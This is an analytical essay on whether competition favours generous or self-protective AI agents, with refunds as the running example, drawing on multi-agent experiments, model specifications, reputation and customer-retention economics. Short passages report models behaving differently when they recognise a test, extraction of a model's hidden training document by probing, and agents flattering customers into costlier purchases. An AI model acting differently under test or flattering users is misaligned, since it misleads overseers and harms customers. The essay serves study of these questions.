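| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, selection worked strongly against aggression. The payoffs to GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies show why. Its cooperative agents earned 3.00 a round from each other and 1.07 from aggressive agents, while its aggressive agents earned 1.08 from cooperative ones and 1.02 from each other. These payoffs are almost the same as those of conditional cooperators and payoff maximisers that can see each other's dispositions, because a cooperator in a 1,000-round match loses very little by learning its opponent's disposition through play.

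Errors removed most of this advantage, because a conditional cooperator cannot tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. With both errors and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents took over about as often as expected from their starting share, or slightly less.

Zúñiga Bolívar also warns that asking models to criticise and improve their strategies can make aggression more successful. After this step, the share of evenly mixed starting populations that Claude's aggressive agents took over rose from 2 to 23 per cent. But the improved strategies were also less aggressive, and the gap in how often Claude's cooperative and aggressive agents cooperated shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. Part of the apparent success of aggression therefore came from agents that had mostly stopped being aggressive.

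Strategies described as "aggressive" also behave differently from model to model. In *Not a Monolith* (2026), a follow-up with Chinese models, aggressive strategies from Qwen3-Max never cooperated, while those from GLM-5.1 cooperated 28 per cent of the time even with each other. The results may not hold in larger markets. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions a study by Willis and colleagues in which newer models led to worse outcomes in populations of hundreds of agents, but does not resolve the disagreement.

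Unlike the experiments above, *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) hid agents' dispositions in one condition and revealed them in another. It simulated a society of hunter-gatherers in which agents inherited one of four moral types from their parents. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who would do the same, kin-focused agents helped relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody.

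When agents could see each other's types, universal agents lasted to the end in four of eight runs and selfish agents in two of eight. When types were hidden, universal agents lasted to the end in all four runs and selfish agents in none. This seems to contradict the theory, in which hidden types favour payoff maximisers.

Three features of the experiment weaken the contradiction. Agents met repeatedly and could work out each other's types from their behaviour, so hiding the labels reduced observability without removing it. The selfish agents were also not payoff maximisers. They had children but did not feed them, although newborns usually needed food from a parent to survive, and this may account for some of their failure. Finally, there were very few runs. If visibility made no difference to universal agents, a gap as large as the one observed would still appear about one time in seven.

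### A labour market with optional payments

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built something closer to a real market. Twenty-five agents, drawn from five models, hired each other for coding, data analysis and office work over 24 rounds. The hiring agent had to pay half the agreed price and, after seeing the work, decided how much of the other half to pay. Paying the rest is generous in the sense used here, since the hiring agent's immediate payoff is higher if it keeps the money.

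Agents mostly paid what they owed, and only 14 per cent of adequate work earned less than 95 per cent of the agreed price. Agents with a better record of paying also tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. A good record may have attracted better offers, but models that pay reliably might also be better at the work, or richer agents might find it easier to pay.

The market removed its poorest agent every six rounds and copied its richest, and the copy inherited the parent's model and skills. That allows at most four replacements in 24 rounds, too few to show which dispositions spread. Liu and colleagues instead compared whole markets under different conditions:

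- **Instructed dispositions.** Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce payment problems. Where agents had adversarial instructions, there was less trade between different models.
- **Disclosed identity.** When agents could see which model family a counterpart belonged to, trade between families fell sharply. This was the largest effect in the study, and it brought no general improvement in quality or wealth.
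- **Faster replacement.** Removing three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate, severely reduced both the quality of work and agents' wealth.

The second result is assortative matching by model family. This would help generous agents only if families differed in generosity, and an agent that prefers its own family may be choosing partners for reasons unrelated to their behavior.

The third result shows that stronger selection does not always make a market more productive. Agents in the normal market formed lasting two-way trading relationships. Faster replacement would cut these short, but the experiment did not test whether this caused the decline.

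### What a direct test would need

Testing whether competition removes generous agents would require combining features that these experiments have only separately. Researchers could run one model under different prompts, each with an unconditional, conditional, capped or self-protective refund policy. Customers, some of them dishonest, would make claims and then decide whether to buy again. Researchers would choose which prompts to copy based on the shop's full profit, including those later purchases. They could copy prompts word for word, or allow rewriting and run a neutral control alongside.

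The researchers would need to measure generosity separately, because the number of refunds in the market also depends on how many customers ask. After each round of copying, they could give every agent the same true and false claims and record which ones it granted. Vallinder and Hughes suggested testing new strategies against a fixed population as a similar check for biased copying.

The theory is mostly about entrants, so the test should include them. Two generous agents could enter a population of eighteen self-protective ones, and vice versa. In a Moran process without selection, the two entrants would take over by chance in 10 per cent of runs, so ten runs would provide very little evidence of selection. Zúñiga Bolívar used 500 runs per condition, which takes little compute when the strategies are fixed code. With live models, 500 runs would cost about $5,100 at the $10.21 that Vallinder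 and Hughes paid for each Claude run.

The researchers would then vary whether customers can see a shop's policy before they buy, whether they return, and whether dishonest customers can seek out lenient shops. They could model the dishonest customers on the hostile agents in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Ng and Shen put these agents into a market of 18 traders and improved their prompts over six versions. The most effective version cut honest agents' gains by 13.3 per cent in a market where traders could use a neutral mediator. The study did not measure which agents spread, but researchers could test this by adding a rule that copies the most profitable traders.

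Simulated customers might treat an agent better or worse than people would, as the gap between human and machine partners in the Trust game suggests. El and Zou checked for this by showing human raters pairs of Llama's pitches. The raters preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. A test of generosity could also end with a human check, in which real people make claims to both the agents that selection had favoured and the ones it had removed.

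## How counterparts learn what an AI agent is disposed to do

In the models where visibility helps generous agents, a counterpart sees an agent's preferences and works out from them what the agent will do. Real counterparts rarely have that much to go on. The customer with the broken headphones might know any of four things about a shop's support agent:

| What she knows | What she can infer about her claim |
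|---|---|
| It is an AI | Very little |
| It runs on a particular model | How that model usually behaves in tests |
| The shop's instructions to it | The shop's policy, if the agent follows it |
| How it decides claims like hers | Whether she will get her money back |

The theory assumes that the counterpart can predict the agent's decision. It helps her to know that the agent is an AI, which model it runs on or what the shop told it only if this improves her prediction. Knowing only that it is an AI can even make her treat it worse. In the American Trust game described earlier, people shared less than half as often with an AI agent that had trusted them as with a person who had.

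### What the model's name reveals

Knowing which model an agent runs on can help a counterpart predict its behaviour, because models differ widely in how readily they cooperate. In Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. Anthropic's four larger models all fell between 69 and 71.5 per cent, and its two cheapest were close to 40. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8. The 25 models were much more alike in games of coordination and competition.

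Some of these differences may come from the models' opponents, since only the less advanced models played against each other in addition to fixed strategies. But GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even after its partner had cooperated, so the difference in opponents can't fully explain the gap between the two extremes.

A deployer's instructions can make the model's name a much less useful guide to how an agent will behave. Suppose a purchasing agent is a conditional cooperator that cooperates when the odds that its counterpart will cooperate are better than even, and it learns that its counterpart runs on Opus 4.6. If agents built on that model cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time in this market, the purchasing agent would cooperate. But if 31 per cent of the firms using the model told it always to defect, the rate would fall to 49 per cent and the purchasing agent would defect. Affonso planned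 to test how goals and personalities in the prompt change a model's behaviour but did not do so at scale, so we can't tell from his figures how much a deployer's instructions change a model's disposition.

An agent's tendency in one kind of game may not carry over to another. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. A firm could therefore be right to trust an agent's stock figures and still find that it bargains hard over price.

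Counterparts can sometimes work out which model an agent runs on without being told. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites studies that found persistent stylistic "fingerprints" in the output of different AI systems, though identifying a model this way is imperfect. It may also be easier for some developers' models than for others. When Affonso compared the text that models wrote while choosing their moves, Anthropic's models wrote very much like each other, but OpenAI's typically wrote more like another developer's models than like each other. Affonso has published his data with an interactive explorer, so anyone who can guess the model can look up how it behaved.

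### Published specifications

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, each agent also provides an "Agent Card" with basic facts about itself.

| Document | What it discloses | What deployers can change unseen | Who checks behaviour |
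|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Rules, defaults and whose instructions take priority | Most defaults | OpenAI, using its own tests |
| Claude's constitution | The values and priorities Anthropic trains for | Behaviour within Anthropic's limits | Anthropic, which reports gaps in its system cards |
| Agent Card | Identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements | The instructions behind the card | Nobody, as part of the card |

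The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the deployer (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), then those from the user. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the deployer's instructions and may have goals that conflict with the deployer's.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a shop's AI assistant whether it can give refunds, and the assistant correctly answers that an in-store associate must approve them. It should not add that it has instructions to sound empathetic when it turns people down. The user learns what the agent can do for her, but not everything the shop has told it. OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse to reveal confidential instructions rather than lie about them, though it allows lying as a last resort in a few cases.

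OpenAI gives deployers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". In effect, it predicts that the market will select for generous agents. But a strict rule makes a deployer less competitive only if customers find out about it. The headphone customer discovers the shop's refund rule after she has paid, so the shop loses at most her future business and that of anyone she warns.

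A counterpart can learn little about an agent's generosity from the rules that deployers can't change. Ao and Wu compare four developers and find that all combine some fixed limits with behaviour that deployers can adjust. Google's Gemini, for example, lets deployers choose how strictly it filters harassment or sexual content but always blocks certain core harms. A shop can grant every refund or none and still stay within limits of this kind.

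OpenAI also checks how well its models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 prompts, each a short conversation. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded all the answers, including its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts were simple, everyday requests, and did not cover agents that act on a user's behalf or users who try to trick the model.

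A model that follows the Spec perfectly also follows the shop's instructions, which the customer can't see, so she can't tell from the Spec whether she will get a refund. Better compliance can therefore make the developer's document less useful for predicting how generous a particular agent will be, because more depends on what the deployer wrote.

The model's behaviour can also differ from the published document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the company's current models, and that training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident and cannot cover every situation. The Spec also leaves out other parts of the product, such as memory and monitoring. A support agent that remembers a customer's earlier complaint may treat that customer differently than the same model would without the memory.

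Anthropic relies less on rules. Its constitution mostly explains which considerations Claude should weigh, and Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. It prefers clear rules where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Refunds fit that description, since a customer who believes the agent might make an exception has a reason to keep arguing. But exploiters can also learn from a clear rule exactly how much they can take. If a shop announces that it refunds anything under $50 without proof, it can expect false claims just below that limit.

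According to thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should say when it is declining to help but doesn't have to explain why. A customer can therefore tell a refusal from a failed attempt, but she may not learn what would have changed the decision.

It can also be unclear which models a document covers. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its main, generally available models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the complaint that a good public specification is "cold comfort" if a company's internal models follow a different one. Customers would face the same problem if a developer trained a special model for one deployer.

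Publishing the instructions themselves would reveal more. According to a Lawfare analysis, Anthropic shares its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private, and such prompts can change quickly. But a shop that builds an agent on Claude writes its own additional instructions and is not obliged to publish them.

The Agent Card can help a purchasing agent establish whom it is dealing with and what that agent can do, but Ao and Wu note that the card doesn't certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifiable credentials, digital statements that a recipient can check, as one way of establishing trust between agents.

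If a credential could prove which model and instructions an agent was using, a counterpart with access to the same model could run its own copy on the case at hand and see what it did. This would come close to the visibility that the theory assumes, as long as the agent's behaviour didn't vary much between runs or depend on private data. But the deployer would have to reveal its instructions to everyone who wanted to check, including people looking for weaknesses.

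### Reputation

A counterpart can also learn from how an agent has treated others. Customers might rate the agent or share transcripts of their conversations, and a trading platform might record how often the agent kept its agreements. These sources reflect how the whole deployed system behaves, including the effects of hidden instructions, but each is distorted in its own way.

Ratings measure customer satisfaction, including that of customers who got refunds for faults they invented, so a shop could have excellent ratings even while exploiters are ruining it. Transcripts are more informative because they show what the customer claimed and what evidence the agent accepted. However, people are more likely to share surprising conversations than ordinary ones, and readers may not be able to tell whether a transcript is genuine.

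Records of payments or kept agreements are harder to fake if the platform produces them, but they can still mislead. In Liu and colleagues' simulated labour market, the agents were poor judges of mediocre work. For tasks that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. An agent could therefore have a bad payment record either because it couldn't judge work or because it didn't want to pay for it.

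All these sources describe the past, and a model update can make them obsolete overnight. Affonso found that cooperation changed greatly between generations of similar models, and in opposite directions at two developers:

| Product line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| Google Flash | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

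In Affonso's figures, upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raises the defection rate from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is slightly less than double and not the 33-fold increase he warns of. The number 33 matches the fall in *cooperation* between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. A firm that upgraded would still replace an agent that cooperates half the time with one that almost always defects, and counterparts could not tell this from its ratings.

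Suppose a shop's record proves that its agent was lenient a year ago, but each month there is a one in ten chance that the shop changes the model or the prompt, and the new version is as likely to be strict as lenient. The probability that the agent is lenient today is then only 64 per cent. That would be enough for a conditional cooperator that needs better than even odds, but not for the more demanding ones that keep exploiters out.

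A record also loses its value if an agent can easily start again under a new name. In the running game, an agent with a good record earns 3 per dealing by cooperating. If it defects on a trusting counterpart, it earns 5 once, and then everyone who knows its record defects against it. But if it can take a new identity after each defection and counterparts trust newcomers, it earns 5 every time, minus the cost of the identity. Defecting and starting again therefore earns more than cooperating whenever a new identity costs less than 2.

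Counterparts can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers. Suppose they defect in a newcomer's first two dealings, and the newcomer does the same. An agent that then defects on its first trusting counterpart and changes its name earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 per dealing it could earn by keeping its name and cooperating. This distrust also hurts honest newcomers, who each earn 4 less over their first two dealings than if they were trusted immediately. When identities are easy to replace, the first generous agents therefore have a harder time entering a market, even if reputation would protect them later.

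A platform could attach the record to the deployer instead of the agent, because a firm's legal identity is usually harder to replace than an account name. But the record would then combine everything the firm's agents do. A shop could be lenient with customers who often write reviews and strict with everyone else, and its average rating would mislead both groups.

### Probing

Customers can also test an agent by asking what it would do in various situations, or by making a small claim and seeing how it responds. A shop assistant would soon notice someone who did this repeatedly, but an AI agent without memory of earlier conversations treats each attempt as new. Many customers can also test the same agent at once.

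A few tests can be enough to learn whether an agent is lenient or strict. Suppose half of all shops use lenient agents that grant 80 per cent of claims without proof, and the other half use strict agents that grant 20 per cent. After one successful claim, the probability that a shop's agent is lenient rises from 50 to 80 per cent. After three successes in a row, it is over 98 per cent. If the customers who made these claims share their results, others don't have to repeat the tests.

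Probing can also reveal information that a developer hasn't published. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution on 21 January 2026. A shop's instructions to its agent may therefore become known even if the shop never publishes them.

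Of these channels, probing gives the best indication of how an agent will act in a particular case, because it tests the model, the prompt and the shop's other checks together. Its results can become outdated as quickly as a rating, but the test is easy to repeat. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so an agent's response to a trial claim may be a poor guide to how it would handle a real one.

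### When only one side can see

People can use all these channels to learn about an agent, but the agent usually knows much less about the people it deals with. OpenAI notes that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. The models of partial visibility covered earlier don't describe this case because, in those models, each side is equally likely to see the other's preferences.

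The running game shows what difference this makes. Suppose 60 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, whom we call honest, and 40 per cent are payoff maximisers, who exploit any agent that cooperates. Most agents are conditional cooperators, so honest people cooperate with an agent they know nothing about. The table compares what a conditionally cooperative agent and a payoff-maximising agent earn when each meets people at random.

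| Who sees the other's disposition | Conditional cooperator earns | Payoff maximiser earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Only the agents | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Only the people | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Both sides | 2.2 | 1.0 |

A cooperative agent benefits more from people seeing its disposition than from seeing theirs. When people can see agents' dispositions, honest people refuse to cooperate with a payoff maximiser, so it loses its advantage. If the cooperative agent can also recognise exploiters, it gains another 0.4 by defecting against them. Generous agents can therefore survive without seeing people's dispositions, as long as people can see theirs and meet agents at random.

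Cooperative agents are at risk when people choose which agent to deal with. Suppose exploiters know which agents are cooperative and approach them three times as often as honest people do. Then only a third of the people who approach a cooperative agent are honest, and if the agent continues to cooperate, it earns 1.0, no more than a payoff maximiser. If it noticed the change, it would stop cooperating before exploiters reached that rate, because fewer than half of its counterparts are honest once exploiters come more than one and a half times as often as honest people.

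Honest people also have a reason to look for cooperative agents, but a weaker one than exploiters have. An honest person earns 3 from a cooperative agent instead of 1 from a payoff maximiser, a gain of 2, while an exploiter earns 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. If the time and effort needed to find a cooperative agent are equivalent to a payoff of 3, only exploiters will look. If they are equivalent to 1, both groups will look, and the agent will get more honest business as well as more exploitation.

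Generous agents can do worst when information about them is available but hard to get. If a weakness takes persistent probing to find, the people who find it will mainly be those who plan to exploit it, whereas a published refund policy also reaches honest customers who would never test an agent. Exploiters also have more reason to search, because they can use what they find in many claims, while an honest customer may make only one. A shop that wants to gain from being generous therefore has a reason to announce its policy clearly, even though exploiters will read it too.

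The imbalance is smaller between two purchasing agents, because each can question the other and check its record, but it may not disappear. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Such assistants may also be better at discovering what a weaker agent will accept.

Deployers can reduce the imbalance by giving their agents information about customers, such as how many claims an account has made and how many turned out to be false. This helps even if the agent can't recognise everyone. In the table's example, if it identifies half of the exploiters without mistaking any honest people for them, it earns 2.0, which is half of the extra gain from seeing everyone's disposition.

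## Customer goodwill as a payoff to generous agents

In the refund example, a lenient shop gains from an honest claim because the customer's later purchases more than repay the refund. If real customers behave this way, profit alone can explain why the lenient agent survives. Each refund looks generous on its own, but a payoff maximiser that took future purchases into account would grant it too.

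Customers can learn the agent's disposition from how the shop treats them and then decide whether to come back, so this kind of gain doesn't require them to know it before they first buy. Fortune (2024) describes a business owner who was pleasantly surprised when Amazon refunded her for a desk and let her keep it. Retailers are reluctant to publicise when they grant these *returnless refunds* because they fear abuse. The policy can still keep existing customers, even though it can't attract new ones while it is secret.

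As long as every customer might return, an agent that values the customer's gain for its own sake grants the same refunds as one that grants them only because it expects later business. When a customer is closing her account for good, only the first agent grants the refund, so it earns its deployer slightly less.

### What a retained customer is worth

Suppose a customer brings the shop a net margin of *m* in each year that she stays, and stays for another year with probability *r*, the *retention rate*. The shop values money a year from now at 95 per cent of money today. Her first year is then worth *m*, her second 0.95*rm*, her third (0.95*r*)²*m*, and so on. These add up to

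customer value = *m* / (1 − 0.95 × *r*).

With a self-protective agent, the margin is 10 and the retention rate is 0.80, so a customer is worth 10/0.24, or 41.7. A generous agent makes concessions averaging 1 a year to each honest customer and 6 to each exploiter, which raises the retention rate to 0.85. If 10 per cent of customers are exploiters, the concessions average 1.5 per customer and reduce the margin to 8.5. A customer is then worth 8.5/0.1925, or 44.2.

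Under the generous agent, an honest customer is worth 46.8 and an exploiter 20.8. One exploiter cancels the gain from about four honest customers, so the generous agent loses its advantage when exploiters make up about 20 per cent of customers.

The example is heavily simplified. It assumes that exploiters buy as much as honest customers and stay just as long, and that the policy doesn't affect how many exploiters there are, though in practice it would. It also assumes a constant retention rate, although customers who have stayed for years are usually less likely to leave, and it ignores referrals. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

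| Change to the example | Self-protective | Generous, with 10% exploiters | Advantage ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 44.2 | 20% exploiters |
| Retention rises to 0.83 instead of 0.85 | 41.7 | 40.2 | 4% |
| Each exploiter takes 12 instead of 6 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 9% |
| Every 20 customers of the generous agent bring in one more | 41.7 | 46.5 | 28% |
| Customers can't easily leave, so retention is 0.95 with either agent | 102.6 | 87.2 | No advantage |

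Retention matters most. If generosity raises it by 3 percentage points instead of 5, the shop can afford only a few exploiters.

### How customers respond to leniency

Research on return policies supports the claim that customers reward lenient shops. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016), in *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions*, combined the results of 21 papers and distinguished five ways a policy can be lenient: time, money, effort, scope (which goods qualify) and exchange (cash or store credit). According to RetailWire, they found that leniency increased purchases overall and increased returns by a smaller amount.

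Part of that effect comes before the purchase, because customers risk less when they can return an item. This part depends on the shop announcing its policy, so it gives little evidence about how customers respond to an unexpected concession afterwards. Andrew Petersen, a marketing researcher quoted in the American Marketing Association's *Lenient Return Policies Can Increase Sales* (2017), argues that a satisfactory return itself strengthens the relationship with the customer and can lead to further purchases.

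The largest estimates come from Amanda Bower's 49-month study of two online retailers. MarketingProfs' *The Real Cost of an Exasperating Online Returns Process* reports that customers who got free return shipping later bought 58 to 357 per cent more, while those who paid for it bought 74 to 100 per cent less. Effects of this size would justify much larger concessions than those in the example. But the customers who paid may have differed from the others in other ways that affected their later purchases, so the policy may not explain the whole gap.

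Taking leniency away also reduces goodwill. In three experiments described in Inside Retail's *Retailers tough return policies spark customer backlash*, 1,500 Americans imagined being loyal customers of a fictional retailer. When it restricted a long-standing lenient return policy, they became less willing to buy from it or recommend it. A shop that replaces a generous agent with a strict one may therefore do worse at first than if it had always been strict.

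Surveys probably exaggerate how many customers leave. In Blue Yonder's *Nearly Half of Americans Who Shop With AI Have Returned a Recommended Item* (2026), 82 per cent of Americans said they would shop less, or not at all, at a retailer that limited their returns because they returned things too often. Only 29 per cent said they had stopped using a retailer that became stricter in the past year. The two questions differ, and some respondents may not have encountered a stricter policy, but the gap is a good reason to give more weight to what customers did than to what they say they would do.

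### How much customers take

The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) puts fraud at 9 per cent of returns in the United States. The figure is an estimate by merchants that track fraud, and excludes *wardrobing*, in which customers wear clothes and then return them for a full refund.

Exploiters may make up a smaller share of customers than of returns. If each exploiter makes five claims for every one that an honest customer makes, 9 per cent of returns would come from about 2 per cent of customers, far below the 20 per cent limit in the example. However, most of these returns involve sending something back, and an agent that pays without asking for proof might face a much higher proportion of false claims.

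Milder dishonesty is common. ConsumerAffairs' *Return policies are increasingly deciding where Americans shop online* reports on a 2026 survey of 1,000 American consumers commissioned by the returns company Loop. In it, 44 per cent admitted giving a reason for a return that wasn't completely accurate, and 31 per cent said they had sent back a different item from the one they bought. Loop sells software to retailers and surveyed only people who had recently returned something, so these figures may not represent all shoppers.

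Dividing customers into honest people and exploiters may therefore be wrong, but the example doesn't depend on this division. The generous agent does better as long as its concessions average less than about 2 per customer a year, or a fifth of the margin, whether a few people take 6 each or many take a little more than they should.

Retailers have recently become stricter about returns. In the National Retail Federation's survey, 72 per cent of merchants had started charging for at least one way of returning goods in the past year, up from 66 per cent in 2024. Among those that charged, 40 per cent ranked shipping costs as one of their top two reasons, 40 per cent ranked processing costs and 29 per cent ranked fraud. The charges didn't reliably reduce fraud, since 42 per cent of merchants reported less of it and 44 per cent reported more. Thirty-seven per cent said they had lost customers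 over the fees.

### When the firm that gains isn't the firm that pays

Competition has sometimes spread generous policies quickly. The Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo introduced returnless refunds for perishable goods in 2021 and later extended them to other products. Caixin's *How Refund Only and Shipping Insurance Are Undermining Merchants' Interests* (2024) describes how pressure from Pinduoduo led its rivals Taobao, JD.com and Douyin to adopt similar rules by the end of 2023.

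But when platforms granted no-return refunds, merchants lost both the goods and the revenue, while the platforms benefited from shoppers who stayed. TechNode's *China's e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash* (2025) also reports that merchants accused platforms of granting refunds without properly investigating claims, and that professional scammers abused the policy. Chinese courts handled about 500 disputes over such refunds between 2021 and July 2024, according to KrASIA's *China's e-commerce industry pushes back on no-return refunds*.

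The policy's spread is therefore weak evidence that such refunds pay for themselves. Suppose a refund costs a merchant 30 and brings in 20 of later business, all of it to the platform. Together they lose 10, but the platform gains 20, so it will keep the policy if it considers only its own accounts. An AI agent that a platform runs on behalf of its merchants could spread for the same reason.

Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou announced that they would revise their refund-without-return rules after widespread abuse. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese E-Commerce Platforms to End Refund-Without-Returns* (2025), relaying Reuters, says that the authorities had asked the platforms to stop forcing these refunds on merchants, and that after July only a merchant would be able to initiate one. The end of this generous policy was therefore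 not purely the result of market forces.

Generosity can survive when whoever bears the cost makes the decision. Lin's *Delegating Returnless Refund Authority to Sellers* studies a platform that let highly rated sellers decide returnless refund claims. The sellers rejected opportunistic requests more often and improved their service, but they spent more on negotiating with customers. Their generosity had become more conditional, and the extra spending went on telling customers apart.

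### Goodwill when the agent is an AI

The closest test of an AI agent's generosity is a randomised experiment with nearly a million customers of an online shopping platform. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang compared the usual process of returning goods for a full refund with one in which an AI system offers a partial refund and lets customers keep the goods. The AI offers increased refund payments, but also reduced processing costs and led to more purchases later. Profit rose overall, though customers also showed signs of strategic behaviour.

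This experiment supports the goodwill argument better than any survey, because the offers were assigned at random and the researchers tracked what customers bought afterwards. It doesn't show that later purchases alone paid for the extra refunds, since the platform also saved money by not handling returned goods. The policy and the decision-maker also changed together, so customers may have been responding to the easier refund rather than to anything about the AI. The offers were also limited to partial refunds.

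How an AI agent treats customers while handling a claim may also affect goodwill. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Taobao in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and about 680,000 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled routine cases, while others handled every case themselves. In routine cases, the AI agent reduced average chat length by 16.8 per cent, but ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to contact the platform again about the same problem within a week.

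The AI agent and the workers followed the same standard procedures, so there is no reason to think the AI was less generous. Customers rated chats that the AI finished without human help 0.858 points lower than comparable chats with a person, but they came back with the same problem about equally often. Wang and colleagues suggest that communication style explains the lower ratings. If so, a shop could get less goodwill from a refund because of how its agent talks.

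*Service recovery*, the attempt to put things right after a failure, depended heavily on when a person took over from the AI:

| Why a person took over | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|
| The software detected a problem the AI couldn't solve | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker stepped in before any alert | −0.524 | −3.2 points (uncertain) |
| The software detected that the customer was frustrated | −0.928 | +6 points |

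Workers who took over from the AI after customers became frustrated sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than workers who handled similar chats from the start. Some of these customers may have been harder to please from the beginning, so the late takeover may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a concession creates more goodwill if the agent makes it early than if the customer has to fight for it.

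Results are better when the AI assists a person instead of replacing one. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that an AI assistant for Alibaba's support workers improved speed and customers' view of the service overall, although the best workers got worse. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, surveyed 3,075 customer service professionals and reports that satisfaction improves more than any other measure after firms deploy agents. The Taobao ratings are stronger evidence about satisfaction because they came from customers and had a control group, but they are for an AI agent from 2024. Neither source shows whether customers stayed, and a customer who gives a chat a low rating won't necessarily leave.

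### When goodwill arrives too late to count

In the customer-value example, the generous agent earns less than the self-protective agent from a group of new customers in each of the first three years and more from the fourth year on. Its total discounted profit is still slightly lower after ten years and becomes higher only in the eleventh. Few deployers will keep an agent that long. The wait is shorter for businesses whose customers decide every month whether to stay, because the periods in the formula are then months.

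When a shop with a steady flow of new customers switches to the generous agent, its yearly profit immediately falls by 15 per cent and doesn't pass its old level until the sixth year.

Firms often measure results over much shorter periods. In Salesforce's survey, 70 per cent of organisations that adopted AI agents saw measurable value within 60 days. A firm can notice shorter chats in that time, but many customers won't have needed to buy anything else. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports large randomised experiments on an online platform, including its customer service, that measured short-term sales. A shop that chose its agents by that measure could miss most of the benefit of a good refund decision.

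Even a patient shop has to work out what caused a customer to stay. She might come back because of a refund, a sale or a competitor's bad service. The shop can't find out by comparing customers who got refunds with those who didn't, because people who complain may differ from those who don't. It would have to assign customers to the two agents at random. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in retention from 80 to 85 per cent, it would need about 900 customers per agent and would have to wait a year. A large retailer can easily do this, but a small shop may never have enough customers.

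### When customers can't leave

Goodwill is worth little to a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go. In the last row of the earlier table, 95 per cent of customers stay whichever agent serves them, so every concession is a pure loss. A long contract, a local monopoly, or a platform that customers need for other reasons could have this effect.

Customers may also have nowhere better to go because every shop is strict. An academic interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Q&A* speculated that stricter return policies might have little effect on shoppers if all retailers adopted them. But the first shop to become lenient would then offer something its rivals did not, as Pinduoduo did in China. Uniform strictness is therefore stable only if customers don't notice a more lenient shop, find switching too difficult, or care more about price.

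A support agent's ability to keep a customer also depends on what else the customer thinks of the shop. If the shop's headphones keep breaking, she may accept a refund and leave anyway.

### Generosity and flattery

Customers can also approve of an agent that gives them nothing. Suppose the headphone customer, choosing her replacement pair, asks whether the $200 model is worth the extra money for phone calls. A generous agent tells her that the $60 pair would do, which loses the shop a larger sale. A flattering agent praises her taste and sells her the expensive pair. She may rate both conversations highly, and the flattering agent brings in more money that day. She can tell the difference only when she finds out that she didn't need the more expensive pair.

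If a deployer selects agents by customer approval alone, both generosity and flattery can spread. Generosity leaves customers better off at an immediate cost to the deployer, while flattery costs the deployer almost nothing and may leave customers worse off.

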